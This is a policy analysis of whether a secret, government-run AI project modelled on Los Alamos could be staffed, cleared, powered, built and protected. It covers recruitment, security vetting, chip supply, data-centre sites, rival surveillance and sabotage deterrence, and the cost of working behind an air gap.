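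## Would the researchers come, and could they be cleared?

The Los Alamos planners' first mistake was underestimating how many scientists they needed. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* gives the original figure as 30. Oppenheimer and two colleagues then planned for about 100, with a total staff only somewhat larger, according to David Hawkins in Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's official history. Oppenheimer arrived in New Mexico on 15 March 1943, and by 10 May a reviewing committee wanted about 30 more chemists and technicians to purify plutonium, as well as an engineering programme that would double the project's personnel. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) puts the eventual workforce of Los Alamos and its related operations at "a couple thousand people at most", out of about 125,000 on the whole Manhattan Project at its peak.

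The early figures were too low partly because they were for a physics laboratory. Hawkins explains that the original plan was to finish most of the nuclear research before starting any large-scale engineering. Oppenheimer argued that the engineering couldn't wait, and the committee agreed.

Aschenbrenner's "few hundred researchers" could be too low for the same reason. Building a frontier model takes people with ideas about training, but also people to prepare the data, write the software that lets thousands of chips work together, fix training runs that fail, and test the result.

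The leading AI laboratories each employ thousands of people. They seldom publish how many do research, but the author lists of their technical reports give a rough idea. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has fewer than 300 authors, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model has about 200, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. These lists are a poor substitute for a headcount because companies differ in whom they credit. Still, a few hundred people looks plausible for one lean laboratory and far too few for the merger of several that Aschenbrenner predicts.

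### Does automation shrink the team?

Aschenbrenner's figure also depends on AI doing most of the research. Insiders told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

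The companies reported all these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. More than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In a small outside check, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

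Claude's 26% share of the work probably wouldn't let a laboratory of 1,000 researchers manage with 740, because AI is worst at the work that remains and people have to check its output. But that share rose very fast in six months, so a closed site that opened in 2028 might need far fewer researchers than one that opened today.

A smaller team would be easier to house but not necessarily easier to recruit. When a project depends on 200 people, each of them can bargain harder than one of 2,000 could, and each refusal does more harm to the project. Oppenheimer had this problem with a few senior physicists.

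### Why scientists went to Los Alamos

Oppenheimer had to recruit people without disclosing the purpose of the work, naming the place or knowing how long they would be there, the historian Bob Seidel writes in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. In practice, he could tell scientists something about the work but technicians almost nothing. He later recalled that the idea of "disappearing into the desert for an indeterminate period" disturbed many scientists, and the families of many more.

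By January 1943 only one of the men Oppenheimer had approached, the Cornell physicist Robert Bacher, had agreed to come. At the end of that month Oppenheimer met Bacher and three other physicists in New York. Bacher was horrified to learn that the scientists would have to become army officers. He and Isidor Rabi, a leader of the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the laboratory would lose its scientific independence if superior officers could give it orders. Oppenheimer warned Washington that physicists would stand together on this, and that some who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

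When Groves backed down, he and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime research, wrote a letter that Oppenheimer could show to recruits. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it explained that the work had presidential authority and promised that the laboratory would be civilian through 1943. The scientists would become officers only when the dangerous work of building the bomb began. When Bacher accepted the job, he also handed in a resignation effective the day the laboratory became military, which it never did. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked only as a consultant.

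The scientists' freedom to talk inside the laboratory was also part of a bargain. Many had worked on other secret projects and, according to Hawkins, were "vigorously opposed to compartmentalization". In return for allowing open discussion, the army got a more isolated site with stricter external controls. It also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, so that no officer would control what scientists could say to each other. A few of the most sought-after scientists could therefore set some of the terms on which everybody worked, and top AI researchers would probably try to do the same.

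Fear of a German bomb was a strong reason to accept. In early 1943, estimates of the uranium required doubled, adding almost two months to the schedule. The physicist John Manley recalled thinking that "those two months could mean we'd lose", according to Seidel's *Oppenheimer and his staff arrive*. The Allies feared a German bomb until 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission found how little the Germans had achieved, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

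But fear of a German bomb cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly everybody stayed after that fear had gone. Los Alamos tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered, with many refugees from Nazi Germany on the staff (Aspen Center for Physics, 2023). Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was a rare exception. He left in late 1944 once he learned that there was no German bomb to beat. The war with Japan continued, and people wanted to finish what they had started. Oppenheimer thought that almost everyone knew the job would be part of history if it succeeded.

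Scientists also came to Los Alamos through colleagues. The physicist Robert Wilson's team at Princeton signed up together after its project closed. Wilson described the team as having plenty of spirit and technique but nothing to do. Oppenheimer preferred to hire people he already knew because he thought a small, isolated group would need warmth and trust. Harris and Harris criticise today's AI laboratories for hiring through social networks with little regard for national security. Their criticism is fair, but Los Alamos did much the same, and this hiring probably helped.

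Oppenheimer recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he sought, even with a world war, famous colleagues and a letter invoking the president to help persuade them. Employers refused to release some of the others. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a rival part of the bomb programme at Berkeley, kept one of his staff, and Harvard kept another physicist even though Conant was its president. Felix Bloch came but soon left to work on radar, and Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned over Groves's compartmentalisation.

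Technicians and administrators were even harder to find. Hawkins reports that isolation and restrictions weighed heavily on them, while the scientists mostly put up with these because the work interested them. This may be the most useful finding for anyone planning an AI compound, because the debate is almost entirely about star researchers. The site would also need network engineers, electricians and accountants, who could do much the same job elsewhere without giving up their phones.

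The Soviet government relied less on persuasion. It assigned graduates to their first jobs and could transfer scientists to secret work, then rewarded them with the pay and supplies that closed cities were known for. Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nobody asked him in 1948 whether he wanted to work on the hydrogen bomb, but that the energy he brought to it was his own. He thought the Soviet Union needed the weapon to balance the American one. Conviction and an absorbing problem seem to have made him work hard, as they did his American counterparts.

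### What would they be giving up?

Dean Ball objects that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota, which assumes there would still be startups to join. AI Frontiers, which quotes him, argues that a modern project would have to compete for staff with companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Oppenheimer also had rivals, since the radar laboratory at MIT, the reactor project in Chicago and Lawrence's group in Berkeley had taken many of the best physicists. But these laboratories all worked for the same government, so Conant could ask a director to release somebody and then write to that person about making a sacrifice for the war effort. A president could write such letters today, but the companies would not be obliged to help.

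A government monopoly on frontier training would leave researchers in the position of Wilson's team at Princeton, with skills and colleagues but no project. Many would probably join the government project to use its chips, while some would work on smaller models or move abroad. Ball's objection is therefore strong against a voluntary project that competes with private laboratories, but considerably weaker against a monopoly.

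Pay has changed more than anything else since 1943. Most of Oppenheimer's scientists came from universities, where salaries were modest. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive accused him of exaggerating how common such offers were, but the best-known researchers can earn many millions of dollars a year. The main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000.

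A project could avoid the federal limit by leaving researchers on the companies' payrolls, as most of the American plans would, but that wouldn't fully protect the value of their shares. Much of a researcher's wealth may be in company stock, whose value depends on future sales, and a secret project might not be able to sell its best models. Harris and Harris, who would pay investors from the project's sales, consider dividing the revenue according to the companies' market values at the time of a merger. Staff with shares might benefit, but they would be exchanging stock in a growing company for a share of the revenue from whatever the government let the project sell.

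Wealth may also make some researchers easier to recruit, because someone who has already made a fortune can afford to take a lower-paid job that seems important. Others may see building superintelligence as a calling and want to be part of history, as Oppenheimer's staff did. But a sense of calling can also lead people to refuse, if they think that racing to superintelligence is reckless or that no government should control it.

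Evidence about staff opinion is mixed. Harris and Harris describe a "deep cultural aversion" in most laboratories to anything more than token security, which they say sometimes comes from transhumanist or other ideologies. They also heard from dozens of people, in laboratories and in government, that many technical researchers wanted to tell officials about their concerns but their employers wouldn't let them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew it. Attitudes to the military have since softened, at least among executives. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer and its former chief research officer. The posts were part-time and didn't require them to relocate.

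Planners cannot tell from this evidence what fraction of researchers would accept. People are bad at predicting how they would respond to an emergency, and an attack or a serious AI accident could change many minds within days. Families would change their minds more slowly, because patriotic appeals would not make up for losses such as a spouse having to give up a medical practice in San Francisco.

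### Who could get a clearance?

Many of the researchers willing to come would have trouble getting a security clearance. The Institute for Progress (2025) told the government in March that a majority of PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born. A month later, Harris and Harris quoted an anonymous researcher who estimated the share at the frontier laboratories at well over half.

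AI Frontiers reported in April 2025 that nearly 50% of top-tier AI researchers were originally from China. The figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022 and counted the country of their first degree as their country of origin. It covers researchers worldwide, including many who work in China and would never apply to an American project. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, MacroPolo put the Chinese share at 38%, slightly more than the American share. Some of the researchers counted as Chinese have since become American citizens, which the data on first degrees do not show.

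The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. Naturalised citizens can get one, but investigators look closely at their relatives and property abroad. Top Secret investigations are slow even for people born in the United States. In late 2024 the fastest 90% of cases took around eight months on average, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background checks. Officials can grant interim clearances sooner, but these don't usually give access to the compartmented intelligence kept in SCIFs.

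Harris and Harris want to expand the Limited Access Authorization, a programme for non-citizens. The present rules for contractors reserve it for rare cases in which a foreigner has an unusual skill that a government contract urgently needs. It goes no higher than Secret, excludes intelligence information, and covers only material that the government has approved for release to the person's own country, so a Chinese citizen could see only what the US government had approved for release to China. Issuing more of these authorisations would hardly help unless the government rewrote the rules. The alternative is to keep the work unclassified and let companies do their own vetting, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

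Officials might hesitate to relax the rules because China can put pressure on researchers through their relatives. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that this pressure starts with limits on healthcare or careers and sometimes goes as far as imprisonment. One former security official told the brothers that Chinese students at a Berkeley dormitory panicked during a power cut because they had to check in with someone at set times. The story is second-hand and doesn't show that any of the students were spying, but it illustrates that people can be under a foreign government's control without sympathising with it.

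Several former officers told the brothers that Chinese intelligence targets people, including some American citizens, by ethnicity and not just nationality. Screening researchers by ancestry in response would treat Americans unequally under the law and very likely drive away people the project had no reason to suspect. Asking everybody about relatives and money abroad is more defensible, but it would still fall most heavily on immigrants from China.

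### Refugees, the British and Oppenheimer

The Manhattan Project relied heavily on people whom a cautious security officer might have turned away. Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had left Germany after the Nazis took power. Edward Teller was Hungarian, and Felix Bloch was Swiss. When Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, he was still an Italian citizen, and Italy and the United States were at war. Under the present rules he would have been hard to approve even for a Limited Access Authorization, which gives non-citizens limited access to classified information.

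The British mission brought about 20 more staff from December 1943, who worked in nearly every division. Several were refugees too, including the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch, whose case shows that exclusion can backfire. Britain had kept him off secret radar work because he was an enemy alien. This left him free to study uranium, and in 1940 he and the German-born Rudolf Peierls worked out that an atomic bomb was feasible. Britain later rushed through Frisch's citizenship so that he could go to Los Alamos. Talented AI researchers who failed vetting would also keep working on something, possibly for a rival.

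Groves largely accepted British assurances about the people Britain sent to the Manhattan Project, one of whom, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. This is a reason to check allies' staff directly if an AI project takes in people from, say, Google DeepMind in London.

The refugees are an imperfect precedent for Chinese-born researchers today. Most had fled the government that the bomb was meant to defeat, and Germany did not know that Los Alamos existed, so it could hardly have pressed them for information about it by threatening their relatives. China would know about an American AI project and probably who worked on it. Some Chinese-born researchers are as hostile to their old government as Bethe was to his, but others came to study and stayed, and they may visit their parents every year.

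Oppenheimer was an American citizen from New York and had more trouble with security officers than many foreigners did. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all been Communists, and he had supported left-wing causes himself. Army security officers didn't want to clear him. In July 1943, four months after he moved to New Mexico to run the laboratory, Groves ordered them to issue the clearance without delay, regardless of what information they had on him, because he was essential to the project.

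Groves was probably right to clear Oppenheimer, since the laboratory succeeded and nobody has proved that Oppenheimer spied. But his decision shows that a project in a hurry may waive its vetting standards for someone it can't replace. An AI project with 200 essential researchers would face the same choice many times. A waiver can also be temporary. In 1954, long after the bomb was finished, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, partly because of associations that Groves had known about in 1943. A researcher with a complicated past might hesitate to accept a waiver for that reason.

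### Keeping people in, and keeping them out

American law makes it much easier to exclude researchers than to keep them from leaving. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that judges should generally leave the decision to the executive branch. A company that fires somebody after private vetting has less legal protection, so Harris and Harris want an executive order to shield laboratories from wrongful-termination lawsuits.

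A civilian who wanted to leave the site could resign. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and courts don't force employees to keep working under a contract. Congress could conscript researchers, as it conscripted young men in the 1940s. The army sent some drafted soldiers with technical training to work at Los Alamos in the Special Engineer Detachment. Conscripting established AI researchers would be far more controversial in peacetime, and many could work slowly without anyone being able to prove it.

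The government has more power over what researchers do after they leave. It can prosecute them for revealing classified information, and in 1981 the Supreme Court let it revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. Stopping researchers from doing similar work elsewhere is harder. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone, but no equivalent law covers AI. If Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" meant more than travel rules that a researcher could escape by resigning, it would therefore need new legislation.

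### How many would be there after a year?

The following example, in which all the rates are assumed, illustrates how refusals and clearances combine. Suppose a project wants 500 particular researchers, and 60% of those who accept are American citizens.

In the middle case, half the researchers refuse, which is slightly better than Oppenheimer's result. That leaves 150 citizens and 100 non-citizens. Of the citizens, 20% have clearances after 6 months, 70% after 12 and 90% after 24. For non-citizens, who need a special procedure, the rates at those times are zero, 10% and 40%.

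In the strict case, 60% of researchers refuse to come, no non-citizens are cleared, and the clearance rates for citizens stay the same. In the fast case, only a quarter refuse, perhaps because of an emergency, and private vetting speeds up clearances. Clearance rates at the three dates are 60%, 80% and 92% for citizens and 20%, 50% and 70% for non-citizens.

| Case | Accept, out of 500 | On site after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
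|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 24 | 84 | 108 |
| Middle | 250 | 30 | 115 | 175 |
| Fast | 375 | 165 | 255 | 312 |

In the middle case, slow clearances are the main obstacle at six months, and refusals are the main obstacle at two years. After six months, 30 researchers would be on site. Immediate clearances for everyone who accepted would raise that number to 250, while it would rise only to 60 if nobody refused. After two years, there would be 350 researchers on site if nobody refused, but still only 250 with immediate clearances. A government in a hurry should therefore focus on vetting first, and could do much of it before announcing any project, while the researchers still worked for their companies.

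The example's figures would be lower if they counted people who quit after arriving, and higher if they counted substitutes. Oppenheimer failed to recruit more than half of his first choices and still filled his laboratory, partly with very young scientists such as Richard Feynman, who was 24 when he arrived. AI is also a young field, and a project that lost a famous researcher might find a capable 25-year-old with fewer commitments, whose background would take less time to investigate.

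A project could also let people start work before their background investigations were finished. Los Alamos opened with only about 20 research scientists, and its badges weren't ready, so Oppenheimer wrote passes on ordinary stationery to get them past the guards. An AI project could give new arrivals less sensitive work while they waited for clearance, but it would need its most sought-after researchers on the sensitive work immediately.

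## Could the computing be moved in time, and would rivals leave it alone?

Researchers who passed vetting would still need chips, and a secure building to hold the hardware. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much computing a national project could assemble, and how quickly. They left security out, so their dates are close to a best case.

### How large a training run?

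Berg and Ho made the calculation in two ways, one of which starts from the project's budget. They assume the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, matching Apollo's peak share of American output, and that 80% of this buys hardware. An H100 does about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar it costs, and they expect this figure to improve by 30% a year. They assume the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their full speed, and they double the result because newer training methods use faster, less precise arithmetic. The total is 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

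The other calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. American AI hardware was worth about $99 billion in 2025, and if past trends continued, buyers would add roughly $230 billion a year. A project that controlled nearly all of this hardware would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and could do about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days.

Berg and Ho conclude that a project could manage a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025. Epoch had earlier studied whether runs of about this size would be possible by the end of the decade, so the project would bring such a run forward by around two years.

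The gain is smaller with the Manhattan Project's budget, which would be half of Apollo's. If the computing used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, as the earlier study assumed, halving the budget shortens the gain by about six months, to a year and a half.

Much of the gain would come from pooling the country's chips rather than from government money. Berg and Ho think that pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year, because the largest developer would have four or five times as many chips. The Apollo-sized budget is roughly what the industry was already on course to spend. But pooling means taking chips from other developers and their customers, which is much harder to ask of Congress than an appropriation.

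Proponents admit that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. They also admit that developers normally make smaller trial runs before a very large one, which takes time that extra money can't shorten. Nobody had started such a project by late 2026, so the end of 2027 is no longer a realistic target date.

### $122 billion against $725 billion

Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4% of American output, equivalent to about $122 billion in the economy of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is nearly six times as much, or about 2.4% of output. Apollo reached only a third of that share.

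The comparison is a little unfair because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things like warehouses. But even if only a third went to American AI, the four would still be spending twice as much as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year.

A plan whose first promise is funding, like the commission's, therefore offers the industry more of what it already has. An extra $122 billion would have raised the four companies' investment by about 17%. Some of the money would only have raised the price of chips and turbines, because manufacturers can't quickly make more of either.

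Public money would matter more if investors became reluctant to fund data centres. *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) reports that banks spent more than six months trying to sell debt for Stargate, the data-centre venture involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and had to accept a discount. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk because of its data-centre spending. A government that stepped in during a slump could get a lot of computing cheaply.

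A Manhattan-sized budget could also pay for security, which is probably its best use. One year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of economic output might cover Nevo's full-scale SL5 data centres, which he expected to cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Land, power, chips and parts

The main constraint on a secure site is time. The table gives rough lead times, nearly all from 2025. The work can go on in parallel, so the slowest item matters more than the total.

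| Need | How long it takes | Main obstacle | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | Often well over a year; just over four months for xAI's first Colossus cluster | Security has to be in the design | Harris and Harris; Berg and Ho |
| Gas power plant | 5 to 7 years; just over 2 with permits and parts | Turbines, permits, lawsuits | Harris and Harris |
| Transmission line | 10 years on average | Permits and local opposition | IFP |
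| SL4 security | 1.5 to 2 years | Money and expertise | Harris and Harris |
| Secure AI chips | Longer than power equipment, which takes years | The design has to change before manufacture | Harris and Harris |
| Trusted parts | Years | Dependence on Chinese and Taiwanese suppliers | Harris and Harris |

The table omits land because the government already owns plenty of it. The delays come from environmental review and the lawsuits that follow. Harris and Harris propose that the president exempt secure AI sites from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, but a White House official who had written such exemptions told them they can be hard to defend in court.

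The estimates differ most on power. Berg and Ho don't expect it to hold the project back, because developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas generation in 2027 and the government could claim it under the Defense Production Act. They put the cost at about $8 billion, which is trivial compared with the cost of the chips. IFP reported in its 2025 plan for "Special Compute Zones" that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. Both can be right, because a national project could get turbines in time by taking them from other buyers. The commission's request for a DX rating, which would move the project up the queue, may therefore matter more than its request for money.

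Chips raise a similar problem. Harris and Harris calculate that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could make the equivalent of 11.5 million H100s a year at its Arizona factory if the factory made nothing else, though at the time it mostly made iPhone chips. The chips must then be packaged, which connects them to memory and to each other. TSMC could package about 11 million a year, nearly all of them in Taiwan. At that rate, packaging Berg and Ho's 27 million would take almost two and a half years, although TSMC was expanding quickly. None of these would be the specially secured chips that SL5 calls for.

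The four-month Colossus build is also a weak precedent. xAI saved time by putting the machines in a disused factory in Memphis, which a secure site couldn't do if it needed a new building.

A project that began in early 2027, with legal exemptions and priority access to turbines, might open a secure building in 2029, but it would have to use ordinary chips and many Chinese parts. This is a fairly optimistic guess based on the figures above.

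### Does the building have to be new?

Harris and Harris write in the body of their report that existing data centres "probably" can't be refitted to meet SL5, but their conclusion drops the "probably". The cautious version fits their evidence better. A security expert who works with the laboratories thought SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities, and several other specialists agreed. They may well be right, but they were giving opinions about buildings that nobody had tried to convert.

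The brothers also recommend paying for trial refits alongside trial buildings, because the answer is uncertain. It seems sensible and cheap to start, as they propose, with a single chip or a group of eight, let specialists attack the setup, and scale it up as the faults are fixed.

The later evidence tends to support the brothers' view but is not conclusive. Thiergart and colleagues also expect late changes to buildings to be difficult, but Nevo still wanted the question studied, and nobody appears to have published results from a trial refit.

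If refitting fails, much of the $725 billion is going into buildings that a closed project couldn't use. The government could take over the chips, but it would have to move them to a new site or accept weaker security.

### Old uranium plants for lease

The government has been offering land for AI since January 2025, when President Biden signed an order opening federal sites to data centres that ran on clean energy and met some security requirements. IFP thought that the security requirements were too weak and that the order did too little to speed up permits. Under its proposed Special Compute Zones, companies that built at least 5 gigawatts and protected their models properly would have received faster permits and help with finance.

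The Trump administration kept the plan to use federal land but dropped the insistence on clean power. In 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 federal sites where it might invite companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The largest project so far is at one of them, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In Ellison's *Tiny Piketon Nonprofit Helps Turn Portsmouth Site Toward New Industry*, a department planner says officials originally chose Portsmouth partly for its "secluded, rural nature".

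The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt data centre with 10 gigawatts of new generation, nearly all of it gas. In August OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 gigawatts, with construction continuing through 2032. One company's campus would therefore draw more power than the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho's entire national project needed. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* cites a New York Times report that the campus could cost $500 billion. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI get the lease, according to ConstructConnect, citing Reuters. That guarantee is nearly as large as the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending, scaled to today's economy.

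The site is on federal and private land, and the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls it a "frontier training AI data center". The government won't run it, though the description sounds quite like the first half of a closed government site. SB Energy (2026), a company backed by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026) reports that an Energy Department official said no public money was involved. The campus will presumably have fences and guards, like any large data centre, but nobody has proposed moving OpenAI's researchers there or closing the surrounding towns.

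The second project is at another old enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. The investment firm Brookfield will build a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the energy company NextEra will build the power supply. According to Kimani, the project will take $100 billion of private money in total and be completed in 2032. It isn't government-run or closed either.

The plans for a compound omit the number of staff needed to run the machines, but both projects help to estimate it. OpenAI expects 2,500 operating jobs in Ohio, or about 310 per gigawatt. The Paducah forecast is 600 permanent jobs, or about 330 per gigawatt. At those rates, Berg and Ho's national project would need around 2,400 people to run it, several times Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers. Developers have a reason to overstate the jobs they promise, but even half as many staff would outnumber the researchers.

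The public announcements focus more on jobs, electricity bills and water than on security. If finished buildings can't be refitted for security, anyone who wants the Ohio campus to withstand foreign intelligence agencies has to change the design before builders pour the concrete. Pike County (2026) expects up to 17 data-centre buildings to be built in phases, so the later ones could still follow a stricter design.

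### How fast were Oak Ridge and Hanford?

Groves approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site in September 1942, and its plants sent their first enriched uranium to Los Alamos 18 months later, in March 1944. The Army chose Hanford in January 1943. Its first reactor started up 20 months later, in September 1944, and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945. But Oak Ridge did not produce enough uranium for one bomb until the summer of 1945.

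The Ohio campus may not be much slower. Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, gives 2028 for the first phase, about two years after the public announcement. That date is second-hand and could easily slip.

An AI project can buy most of its equipment, whereas the wartime builders had to invent their machinery. But the wartime builders had first claim on materials, and the government could evict people living nearby. In Ohio, the developer has been negotiating with the county since July 2026. *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 November at which residents spent more than three and a half hours discussing contamination, illness, water, noise and homes. The county had approved a non-binding draft of the main terms. Its lawyer told residents to expect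 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers, roughly as many people as live in the county.

A federal project on federal land could ignore some of this. It would still need roads, water and housing for the builders, and Hanford's construction camp suggests that providing these is a large project in itself.

### What could a rival see?

Hanford and Oak Ridge were secret partly because no enemy could photograph them from above. A rival today would almost certainly notice a site drawing several gigawatts, because satellites would show the cleared land, the cooling equipment and the new power plant, often a year or more before the computers started. Epoch AI already tracks large American data centres using satellite pictures and public permits. The government publishes the Ohio project's permit timetable online.

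Rivals could also notice the researchers moving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests watching whether a country's AI experts have disappeared from public life or stopped publishing. This method worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Several hundred well-known researchers leaving San Francisco in the same month would be at least as easy to notice.

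Satellite images can show how big a cluster is, but not what the model inside it can do. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether someone could identify a training run by monitoring the nearby power grid. An air gap, security clearances and shielded walls would make progress even harder to see, so a rival would know that the project existed but would have to guess how close it was to succeeding.

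### Would a bid for monopoly invite sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the rival would attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They picture the American project as a desert compound, "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". The commission didn't ask for a compound, so that detail is their addition.

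They argue that a country that built superintelligence first might gain permanent military dominance over everybody else, or might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Its rivals would find either outcome intolerable. Wrecking an AI project is much easier than building one, so a rival that saw the project getting close would sabotage it rather than wait. They conclude that a plan for monopoly fails because it assumes rivals won't interfere.

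Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Attacks could start with hacking and corrupted training data and, in extreme cases, escalate to destroying data centres.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a similar warning. The institute wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so they are not neutral about national projects. They expect an American project to alarm other countries, especially if Washington called it a Manhattan Project. China might race harder or threaten sabotage. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium if private companies continue with light regulation. They rate the risk of terrorists and other reckless groups misusing AI as lower under a national project, because fewer people would have the models.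 These ratings are judgements, and they give no numerical estimates.

Barnett and Scher are less sure than Hendrycks and colleagues that deterrence would work. Both sides would need to know which activities would trigger an attack and detect them in time. Leaders would also have to be willing to attack, and destroying a data centre in peacetime would be far more drastic than anything the United States and China now do to each other. For deterrence to work, projects would have to be secure enough to stop terrorists but open enough for rival states to see inside. A site that met SL5 would undermine this arrangement. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might even agree not to put data centres in bunkers.

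Harris and Harris accept much of this picture, some of which they take from private correspondence with Hendrycks, but they argue that sabotage is "just as likely" if private companies carry on alone. They say China is already spying on the laboratories and could hardly push harder than it does. Intelligence specialists told them that China might watch an American company get close, steal what it needed, quietly disrupt the company's remaining work and let its own firms finish.

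They also point out that a Chinese state bank announced a trillion-yuan AI investment within days of the announcement of Stargate, a private venture. The bank can't have planned the investment in a week, so the timing is weak evidence that it was reacting to Stargate. But a rival worried about an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio would have reason to worry no matter who held the lease.

"Just as likely" still seems too strong. A government racing for superintelligence can't claim, as a company can, that it wants customers. The brothers' plan to disrupt Chinese projects would also give China a reason to retaliate that it doesn't have against a company. Government ownership might discourage the most open attacks, since bombing a federal laboratory would mean war, but it wouldn't deter covert sabotage in the same way.

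One reader of Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a forum post introducing the paper, questioned how much damage covert sabotage could do, commenting that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks and that the United States has dozens of large data centres run by different companies. The objection is reasonable for the industry as it is now, but much weaker for a national project that has put most of its chips in one place, particularly if the kind of cheap physical attack that worried Harris and Harris could close that site for months.

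Moving to the desert would make this somewhat worse. An attack on a data centre near a city could kill many bystanders, which gives a foreign government a reason to hesitate. The empty land that Harris and Harris want would spare those people, but it would also make the site easier to attack without starting a war.

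## Could AI research work cut off from the internet and from customers?

Even if nobody attacked the site, it would have to keep up with laboratories that have ordinary internet access. It is unclear how much an air gap would slow it down. Barnett and Scher list the burden of SCIF rules on government projects as an open research question, and nobody seems to have measured it for a frontier AI laboratory.

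### A working day behind an air gap

A researcher at an ordinary laboratory who reads about a promising training method can download the code, ask an AI assistant to adapt it, start a small experiment the same morning and email the paper's author about the result. In an air-gapped building, someone would first have to bring in the paper and the code, and she couldn't email the author from inside.

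Files can enter the site through a data diode, a one-way link with a light source on the outer side and a light sensor on the inner side, so nothing can travel back. The site can also keep its own copies of what researchers normally download from the internet. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| What the laboratory uses | Possible replacement | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | An internal copy, updated in screened batches | Days for each update |
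| Outside papers | A nightly one-way transfer | About a day, and no easy way to question the authors |
| Cloud tools | Similar tools on the site's own servers | Months to set up, then fairly little |
| AI assistants | The laboratory's own models, run inside | Little for writing code, more for anything that needs the live web |
| Fresh training data | One-way transfer after screening | Days or weeks per batch |
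| User feedback | Tests by staff, or records from a separate public product | Weeks, with a smaller or less relevant sample |
| Revenue | Government money, or sales of a different model | None while the money lasts |

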